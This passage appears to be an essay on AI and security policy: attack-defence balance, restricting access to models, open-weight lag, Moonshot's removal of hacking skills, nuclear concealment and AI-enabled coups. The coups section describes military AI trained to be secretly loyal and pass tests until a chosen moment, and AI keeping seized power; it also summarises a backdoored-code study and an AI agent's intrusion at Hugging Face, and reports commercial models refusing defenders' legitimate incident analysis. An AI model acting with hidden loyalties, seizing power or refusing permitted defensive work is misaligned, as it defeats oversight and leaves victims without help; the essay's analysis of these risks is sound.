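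These prices leave out radar and crews. Russia has also introduced faster, jet-powered drones, which are harder for cheap interceptors to catch. Spending more than the attacker can still make sense, as when a defender fires a $4 million missile at a $40,000 drone that is about to destroy a $50 million power station. But the defender soon runs out of such missiles, and needs them against ballistic missiles, which small interceptor drones can't stop.

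### Why there is no single balance

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, noted that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons, which suggests that attack and defence tend to improve together. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. This seems right, because if attack became much easier, some victims might surrender at once or avoid the conflict, and fewer people might die.

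The balance between attack and defence can also shift a lot in particular fields while staying steady on average. Siege cannon, for example, gave attackers the advantage for about a century. A single weapon that a society couldn't stop could endanger it, whatever the average across all weapons.

Even within one field, the balance depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who needs one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences, but a blackmailer who will take money from any hospital can try a thousand and attack the weakest. Improving the best-defended hospitals doesn't stop him.

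The answer also depends on how long defenders have to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Anthropic noted that the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals and companies around the world, came 59 days after Microsoft published a patch. Most owners had time to install it, though many didn't. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that AI could now produce a working attack within hours of a patch's release. The table compares what WannaCry's 59-day delay and the four-day delay in Google's example mean for owners who install patches at different speeds.

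| Owner of the machine | Days exposed if the attack comes after 59 days | Days exposed if it comes after 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| Browser user whose updates install within 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| Company that takes 30 days | 0 | 26 |
| Hospital that takes 90 days | 31 | 86 |
| Owner of a machine that no longer gets repairs | until it is replaced | until it is replaced |

Faster attacks make no difference to the browser user, who also gains from every flaw that Mozilla repairs. They expose the company, which was previously safe, although it is no slower than before. The last row also describes a real problem. In October attackers disrupted refrigeration in French supermarkets, and the manufacturer Danfoss said most of the systems that failed were older models for which it no longer issued repairs. Those supermarkets would have to buy new equipment to benefit from anything defenders had learned.

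## How long access can be restricted

Restricting access to a new tool can delay attackers, which helps anyone who is slow to install repairs. Even critics of restriction such as Toner accept that a short delay may help, while its strongest supporters want some capabilities to stay in few hands permanently. How long a restriction can last depends heavily on what it restricts, and differs greatly between uranium and software.

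### The frontier and a fixed capability

Toner distinguishes the frontier, which stays expensive, from a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper, so the same policy can work for one and fail for the other. She thought export controls on chips could realistically limit who builds the largest computing clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. But they can't stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, and a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

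A little arithmetic shows why high prices give only temporary protection. If a capability costs *C* at first and its cost falls tenfold every *h* years, a group with a budget of *B* can afford it after

*h* × log₁₀(*C*/*B*)

years. The table assumes a starting cost of $100 million and a tenfold fall every two years, which is how fast the cost of matching GPT-3 fell.

| Budget | Years until the group can afford it |
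|---|---|
| $10 million | 2 |
| $1 million | 4 |
| $100,000 | 6 |
| $10,000 | 8 |

A policy that made training ten times as expensive would add only two years to each row. That could be very valuable if defenders needed two years, but it wouldn't keep the capability away from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which was ready to spend millions of dollars.

Some people argue that restricting access to the newest models is enough, because defenders who have them can protect everyone against people using older ones. Toner thought this might work to some extent in some cases. It works best when the model can do most of the defending itself, and less well against a pandemic, where people would still have to give the injections.

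### Why uranium has lasted

A bomb also needs roughly as much bomb-grade uranium now as it did decades ago, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) attributed the success of inspections to the difficulty of getting the material and the visibility of the plants that make it. A state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, which outsiders would struggle to notice. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium usually takes large buildings or produces detectable emissions, so inspectors concentrate on those steps.

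This bottleneck remained even though the knowledge leaked. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, which still never built a bomb. A design is not much use without working centrifuges and uranium to enrich.

An inspector can discover a theft of uranium by finding that the stock is short, but this check doesn't work for AI models, because copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. The thief can then give copies to many other people. The chips used to train a model are physical and fairly easy to count, but once any developer in any country publishes the weights, other people no longer need to do the training. Restricting access to a model therefore stops hindering many attackers once someone publishes an equally capable one.

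### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this delay by measuring how long before each open-weight model's weights became public a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
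| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

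The figure at release therefore understates how long some capabilities stayed closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If no other open model overtook K3 before K3.1 Pro's release, abilities just beyond K3's had been available only in closed models for 195 days by then. The newest abilities that K3.1 Pro matched had been closed for 64 days. The midpoint of these two periods is about 130 days.

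Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The lag may be longer in practice than well-known tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind and thought its benchmark results overstated its ability.

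All of these figures are measured from the date the public could first use a closed model. As Raschka noted, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company gives such a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, those defenders get more time than the published lag.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 AI chips for running it. In September, the best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fitted on one chip was 23 points below. A person with one chip is therefore much more than four months behind. He could rent a bigger machine or pay a company that hosts open models, but either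 would give somebody a chance to notice what he was doing.

### What an attack costs to run

The price of using these models is also falling. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's estimates for a long simulated cyberattack in which a model processes 100 million tokens, or pieces of text. At advertised prices, each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. $1,000 would pay for 11 attempts with Opus and about 840 with DeepSeek.

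These prices are for the same amount of text, and a cheaper model may need more attempts to succeed. They also leave out the attacker's time and the work of getting access to a target. Still, the cost of the model is now unlikely to stop anybody with a serious plan. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

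### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers who are going to publish their models anyway can try to remove the most dangerous skills first. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, when the model learns by practising. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

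Moonshot then tested the released model against a version trained without the cuts. Each had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
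| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match the uncut model's chance of succeeding within three. Extra attempts would probably help less than this on real tasks, which vary in difficulty and include some the released model may never solve. But the cuts still seem to be a fairly small obstacle to a patient attacker.

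Most of the skill survived because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it already knows much of what they need to break it. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, including on hacking material, and Moonshot can't recall the copies. Removing data might work better for biology, since a model can be very useful to most people without knowing how to make a virus deadlier. The hacking result is weak evidence about whether it would.

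Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, rather than to make the model harmless, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. By that standard the cuts look reasonable, since the uncut model would have beaten DeepSeek's by about five points and the released one scored about five points below it. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations inspect old software that nobody else checks. But if every developer stays just behind the best available model, the skill available to attackers will keep rising as the best models improve.

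### Whom withholding delays

A restriction that lasts a year on average may last a month for a foreign intelligence service and ten years for a bored teenager. It may also delay the hospital that wanted the model for its own defence. Commey built a model to compare these delays. When a developer withholds a model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on the original's answers or wait for a foreign release. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate *λ*, the share of it that has one after *t* years is

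1 − e^(−*λt*)

Commey set the rate at 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which implies average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured either. Releasing the model immediately would give it to everyone, so by a given date, release increases a group's access by the share of its members who would otherwise still be waiting.

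| Time since withholding began | Attackers with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Added to attackers by release | Added to defenders by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 79% | 84% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 15% | 25% |

On these numbers, release helps defenders more at every date because more of them would otherwise still be waiting for access. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release after a year gives access to an additional 82% of attackers but only 22% of defenders. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

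Restrictions can hold back defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2 on their own machines. The intruding agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing, so withholding that model from the public had not prevented the attack. One incident can't show how often safeguards hinder defenders, but refusing a victim's request for help during a break-in is a serious failure.

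### Casual attackers

The table leaves out people who would misuse a model if it were freely available but wouldn't go to much trouble to get one. Their substitute rate is close to zero, so release has nearly its full effect on them. Even a fairly small amount of harm from this group can outweigh the advantage to defenders.

For example, suppose full access provides 100 units of protection when all defenders have it and causes 100 units of harm when all skilled attackers have it. After one year, release has added 50 units of protection and 39 of harm, a net gain of 11. If casual attackers would do another 20 units of harm with the model, the net gain becomes a net loss of 9. Release is a net benefit only if they would do less than about 11 units, or roughly a ninth of the harm skilled attackers could do.

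That condition could easily fail for fraud, where there are a great many casual criminals. It might hold for an attack on a well-protected power grid, because casual attackers would probably not succeed even with the model. An expert can remove the safeguards from an open model, but they may deter someone who is only mildly interested, as might the need to rent 64 chips.

Commey also compared four policies: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders a head start before a public release, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards did best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend strongly on which assumptions are included. With a wider range of assumptions, continued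 control did best in 32.3%. Continued control also did much better when casual misuse was high, which supports the simpler calculation above.

A head start helps only if defenders use it quickly enough. If they put protection in place at a rate of *μ* and attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, the chance that a typical defender finishes before either an attacker has a substitute or the model becomes public after *τ* years is

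*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey assumed that *μ* was 2.5, so protection takes about five months on average. A four-month head start then works about half the time, and a one-year head start works 70% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would work only 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first. If protection takes two years on average and attackers need only three months, a one-year head start works just 11% of the time. In that case, helping defenders move faster would be much more useful than giving them longer exclusive access.

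### Helping states to hide nuclear programmes

AI might also cause restrictions on other technologies to fail sooner, including the uranium controls that have worked so well. Allison and Herzog worried that language models could replace some of the specialists a nuclear programme needs and guide less experienced staff through practical problems. Together with 3D printing of centrifuge parts, this could let a state build smaller plants and buy fewer suspicious components, leaving inspectors with less to notice.

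Detection is improving as well. Satellites can pick up heat from reactors and enrichment plants, and software can search shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. But the big improvements have tended to come after a crisis. Inspectors gained broader powers only after it emerged in 1991 that they had largely missed Iraq's secret programme.

Allison and Herzog modelled this as a race between a concealment score, which starts at 20, and a detection score, which starts at 50. Detection improves in steps, while concealment improves smoothly until it approaches a ceiling. In the model, states try to build a bomb secretly about once every 20 years, but up to four times as often when concealment is far ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

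| Concealment initially doubles every | With ordinary improvements in detection | With larger and earlier improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | close to 0% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

The model is meant to clarify the problem rather than predict the future, and its results depend on scores that nobody can measure. Its starting values make detection almost certain today, which seems optimistic given Iraq's concealed nuclear programme. On the other hand, states have often struggled to make new technology work in their nuclear programmes, and even with excellent advice from an AI they would still have to enrich the uranium. The model's most useful lesson is probably that, when concealment improves quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size.

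### What would show that restriction buys useful time

Showing that a restriction is useful requires evidence that it holds back people who would otherwise attack and that defenders make progress in the meantime. Commey listed six quantities that researchers would need but don't have. They include how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who could act only after a public release.

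Investigators could learn how well restrictions work by recording which model each attacker used and how they got it. If a new kind of attack starts only after an open model can help with it, the earlier restriction was probably working. If it starts while only closed models can help, attackers got access some other way, such as through stolen accounts or stolen weights. An absence of attacks would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that nobody was interested in attacking.

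The simplest test of a delay is how many defenders are protected when an equally capable open model arrives. If a four-month delay allows the share of protected hospitals to rise from 20% to 60%, it has helped a great many patients, but a rise to 22% would achieve almost nothing. Early figures from Project Glasswing are discouraging for open-source software. After nearly seven months, which is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag, maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Companies that repaired their own code did much better, so the same delay can be useful to some defenders and almost useless to others.

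Commey proposed that developers who give defenders a head start tie it to specific results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of just a date. Developers should also say beforehand what would make them reconsider, including the release of weights for a comparable foreign model or a failure to deliver the promised protection. Such a plan would make it harder for a company to keep a profitable model to itself and call the delay a safety measure. It would also give supporters of a longer delay better grounds for it than the number of months that had passed.

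## Whether the guardians become the greater danger

As long as a technology is restricted, the people who enforce the restriction can use it while others cannot. Surveillance gives its operators a similar advantage, because they learn far more about the public than the public learns about them. With enough officials over enough years, some will want to abuse this power, and critics fear they could do more damage than the attackers they are supposed to stop.

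### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A plot that needs many helpers is also hard to hide. Suppose each person a plotter recruits has an independent 1% chance of exposing him. With 500 recruits, his chance of keeping the secret is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With 100 recruits it is 37%, and with five it is 95%. If machines replaced 495 of the 500 recruits, a plot that would almost certainly have been exposed would probably stay secret, even though nobody had become less loyal.

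In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski measured how much rulers depend on soldiers by the military participation ratio, the share of the population that the state uses for military purposes. He expected a high ratio to reduce inequality, because rulers have to win the cooperation of many people, and a low ratio to increase it. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought that only the ability to use violence was a basic form of power, and that economic power ultimately derived from it.

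Weapons affect the ratio. Hariri and Wingender, in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023*, summarise Andreski's view that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible and so encouraged political rights, until tanks and aircraft made the mass army obsolete. Orwell had said something similar about muskets and bombers. Railways may have mattered as much as rifles. Using data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) finds that railways let states supply very large armies, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less desirable.

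Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argued in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that rulers have a reason to offer conscripts something, though not necessarily a vote, because unwilling conscripts fight badly. Alexander II freed Russia's serfs while turning a professional army into a conscript one, an example Stack (1980) took from Andreski in *The Political Economy of Income Inequality*. The Nazis took away ordinary Germans' political rights but kept their loyalty with jobs and cheap housing.

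### Do soldiers win rights?

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether conscription leads governments to give more men the vote. In 47 of the 1,371 country-years studied, all from periods when some men still couldn't vote, governments extended the vote to men of additional social classes. The last column of the table assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for four years.

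| Situation | Chance of an extension in a year | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | 1.5% | 6% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% | 9% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% | 40% |

Only the wartime figure differs significantly from the others. Ingesson and colleagues also found that conscription didn't make governments more likely to extend the vote to women alone. This is consistent with the vote being a reward for service, since very few conscripts were women.

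They found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, though, and conscript armies were no better at preventing coups. Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped overthrow Chile's government in 1973. Ingesson and colleagues thought ordinary soldiers find it hard to coordinate a refusal, so officers' attitudes probably matter more. That fits what happened in Moscow, where commanders refused.

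Rulers may have granted the vote out of fear as well as gratitude. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and found that governments extended the vote when revolution seemed more likely. They also found some evidence that war led to reform. On either account, rulers gave rights to people they needed or feared. An army of machines would reduce both rulers' need for soldiers and their fear of crowds.

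People don't automatically lose their rights when their government needs fewer soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking away anyone's vote, and many countries became democratic in the following decades while armies were shrinking. But these governments still needed workers and taxpayers. Some political scientists argue that governments funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily, though others dispute this. A government funded by the output of automated factories might be in a similar position.

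### AI-enabled coups

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how AI could remove this dependence. They thought that systems more capable than people across most kinds of work could enable a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Davidson discussed the report in Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

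The most direct method is open to someone who already governs. A president could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Ordinary coup plotters seldom control the whole army, so they seize a few buildings and a broadcaster and try to convince everyone else that they have won. A president with enough of these AI systems could take full control without having to convince anyone.

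The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could instead train a military AI system to be secretly loyal to them. The system would pass every test and obey its official commanders until a chosen moment. By buying it, the army would unknowingly put its weapons under the plotters' control.

Davidson and his colleagues also worried that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step before openly breaking the law. Restricting access to AI affects this danger most directly, because a rule that keeps the best models from terrorists may also keep them from legislators, judges and rival companies.

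Their answer was to share the strongest systems among several institutions rather than publish them. Congress, the courts, outside auditors and a few competing companies could use a model that a group like Aum Shinrikyo couldn't get. This would weaken a monopoly without giving everyone the capability, but each added organisation is another place where a thief might steal the model.

The report describes possible ways to carry out an AI coup, but there have been no such coups from which to estimate how likely they are. Armies still need many people to fuel, repair and supply their machines. Replacing these people would take years, which should give others time to object. But others may see no reason to object, because each step might look like an ordinary way to save money.

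A coup leader would also run a serious risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* argued that the leader would have to trust the AI systems during the coup, and couldn't easily use people to control them. If the systems had aims of their own, they might keep the power. This ought to discourage a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups aren't always cautious.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

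Facial recognition also lets a government control people with fewer officers. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps Chinese authorities suppress unrest. They gathered records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition technology by local police and security agencies.

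Places with more unrest bought more facial recognition technology in the following three months, so a simple comparison could mislead. Places with more of the technology might have more protests even if it worked well. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder and rain, helped to predict whether a prefecture, a unit of local government, would have some too. Officials can't choose the weather, so the researchers could test whether conditions that usually led to unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

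The weather had less effect on unrest where the police had more facial recognition contracts. An increase of one standard deviation in their stock of contracts, which is a fairly large difference between places, cut the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have led to 20 extra incidents would be expected to lead to about 15. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half, but cameras alone didn't reduce unrest.

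Places with more facial recognition may just have been better run, but purchases of the technology by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest. Past unrest didn't explain the result either. The estimate is imprecise, though. In the simplest version of the analysis, the plausible reduction ranges from almost nothing to about a half. Officials also chose their purchases, unlike the weather, so some unmeasured difference between places could still account for part of the result.

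Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small version of the change that worries Davidson, because it leaves fewer officers on the street who might sympathise with a crowd. Firms that won a security contract in a place with recent unrest had produced about 49% more software within two years, including commercial products. Security contracts therefore helped to pay for better technology, some of which could be useful for further repression.

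Beraja and colleagues didn't claim that AI was the main reason for China's political stability. Fewer protests may not make a government last longer if people stay angry. In November 2022, after years of investment in surveillance, protests against Covid restrictions spread through many Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The police later traced some of the protesters, so surveillance seems to have made protest more dangerous, though not impossible.

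### Could a totalitarian state last forever?

A bad government does more harm the longer it lasts. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing in Econlib (2008), estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He suggested that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than human extinction.

Caplan's argument, outlined in Econlib (2005), is mainly about succession. A founder may be ruthless enough to hold power for life, but the regime survives only if his successors are ruthless too. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let some of its future leaders learn from them or fall badly behind, and what these people see abroad may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its future leaders would have no foreign prosperity to envy. According to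 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan also thought that better surveillance and longer-lived leaders could help such a regime last.

So far, most totalitarian regimes have fallen fairly quickly. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Khmer Rouge governed Cambodia for less than four, and foreign armies removed both. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years. Caplan blamed its end on successors who lost their nerve after Stalin, according to a reader's summary in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*. A world state would face no foreign armies, so the first two cases give little reassurance about it.

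The Soviet case is more encouraging. Stalin might have killed his eventual successors next, which gave them a reason to end mass terror that had nothing to do with the West. Senior officials in a world state would have the same reason. North Korea is the main evidence against this. It has existed since 1948, longer than the communists ruled Russia, and has passed power from father to son twice, although its people are far poorer than South Koreans.

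Suppose there is a one in four chance that a totalitarian world state forms within a thousand years. For Caplan's overall estimate of 5% to hold, that state must then have a one in five chance of lasting another thousand, which means a risk of collapse of about 0.16% a year. One collapse in 74 years of Soviet rule suggests a risk of about 1.4% a year, and at that rate the chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in a million. The world state would have to be roughly eight times as secure as the Soviet Union, which doesn't seem absurd if it had no rivals and could watch every official.

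Such a state may be harder to establish than to maintain. The forum post *Stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. 80,000 Hours put the risk much lower than Caplan did, partly because the path involves several unlikely steps. A global authority set up to stop home-made plagues would already have completed one of these steps. Andreski also worried in 1954 that technology had made it fairly easy to dominate the world, and he doubted that even the United States would stay liberal if it did so.

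### Deaths caused by states and by private attackers

Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* counts over 100 million civilians killed by totalitarian governments in the twentieth century. Nobody has a good total for deaths caused by private attackers, but the Global Terrorism Database records roughly 150,000 deaths from 1970 to 2000. Even if terrorists killed a million people over the whole century, which is probably an overestimate, totalitarian governments killed at least a hundred times as many.

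The comparison leaves out ordinary murders and most killings by rebel armies, both of which would raise the private total a great deal. It also counts the people governments killed but not those they protected from each other. And several of the worst governments, including those of the Bolsheviks and the Khmer Rouge, began as armed private groups. A society that can't control such groups may end up ruled by one, so weak government, like strong government, can lead to tyranny.

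The historical record gives strong reason to fear states with technology like that of the past, but it is a poor guide to weapons that would let private attackers kill on the scale of a state. Suppose a technology created a 0.1% chance each year of a private attack that killed a billion people. The average toll would be a million deaths a year, or 100 million a century, about as many as totalitarian governments caused. But in nine centuries out of ten no such attack would happen, and historians would record private violence as a minor problem.

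The same uncertainty applies to governments. Past tyrants needed many people to carry out their killings, and most tyrants wanted subjects to rule. A tyrant who relied on machines would need fewer accomplices and have less use for the population. Or he might be so secure that he had little reason to kill anyone. His subjects would then suffer mainly from having no way to remove him, a harm that the death toll would understate.

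### Safeguards and where they fail

The simplest safeguard is to give the guardian little power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count a country's uranium, but they command no army and don't read anyone's letters. A body like this could hardly seize power, but it also couldn't stop people from making weapons at home. That is why home-made weapons push people towards something like the High-tech Panopticon.

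If a guardian needs more power, control over it can be divided so that several officials must agree before anyone uses it. This protection weakens if one person chooses all the officials. Suppose nine officials decide by majority, and a president fills one vacancy a year with a loyal friend. The president controls the decision after five years without breaking any rule. Automation adds another weakness, because if all nine officials rely on the same AI system for information, whoever controls that system may be able to get their consent by misleading them. Davidson and his colleagues therefore wanted governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

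Courts can stop officials who exceed their powers, but judges need to hear both sides. A secret American court approved the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in 2006 and kept renewing its permission for years, usually after hearing only the government's arguments. The oversight board and an appeals court could judge whether the programme was legal only because Snowden had revealed it. A majority of the board concluded in 2014 that the law didn't authorise the programme, and the appeals court agreed in 2015.

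Judges also have no soldiers, so their rulings depend on police and officials, who will usually obey a court even when their boss would rather they didn't. Replacing them with machines that obey only the boss would remove that protection. Engineers could build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but this fails if the person giving the orders can also have the systems retrained.

Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties before an army uses an AI system, but they may not find them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Auditors could do better with access to the training data and records of who changed the system, but an audit only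 helps if someone has the power to act on it.

An expiry date on a power forces the legislature to reconsider it. The section of the Patriot Act that the NSA relied on was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times, and it lapsed only in March 2020, after the NSA had given up the telephone programme. Expiry dates can still make a large difference over a long period. If a legislature has a 90% chance of renewing a power every five years, the power has about a 35% chance of surviving ten such votes. The protection fails when frightened legislators renew automatically, or when the guardian can intimidate them. Expiry dates are also awkward when the danger is permanent, as with the published recipe for a pathogen.

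Several rival guardians would address Caplan's worry most directly. People can compare their government with others and, if it lets them leave, move somewhere better. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* stresses this right of exit, which a world government would take away. But rival governments make it harder to stop an attack that threatens everyone, because a plotter can move to whichever country has the weakest controls.

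The table illustrates the trade-off if each guardian has a 0.1% chance per year of a lapse serious enough for a plotter to exploit, and a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny within a century.

| Independent guardians | Chance of at least one serious lapse in a year | Chance that all are tyrannies within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 200 | 18% | practically zero |

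On these numbers, going from one guardian to three cuts the risk of universal tyranny by a factor of 25, while the risk of a lapse only triples. Further guardians bring much less benefit and keep adding to the risk of a lapse. Real governments copy and sometimes conquer each other, so they aren't independent, and the tyranny figures are too low for any number of guardians above one. Rivals may also go to war, or race to build the weapons they are supposed to control.

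Rival guardians can reduce the risk of a lapse by inspecting each other while keeping separate armies and police. The United States and the Soviet Union did this from 1988, when each began sending inspectors to the other's missile bases. These inspections could work because missiles are large and could be kept in only a limited number of places. To confirm that nobody was making a pathogen in a small laboratory, foreign inspectors would need to see far more of a country's territory and of its citizens' lives.
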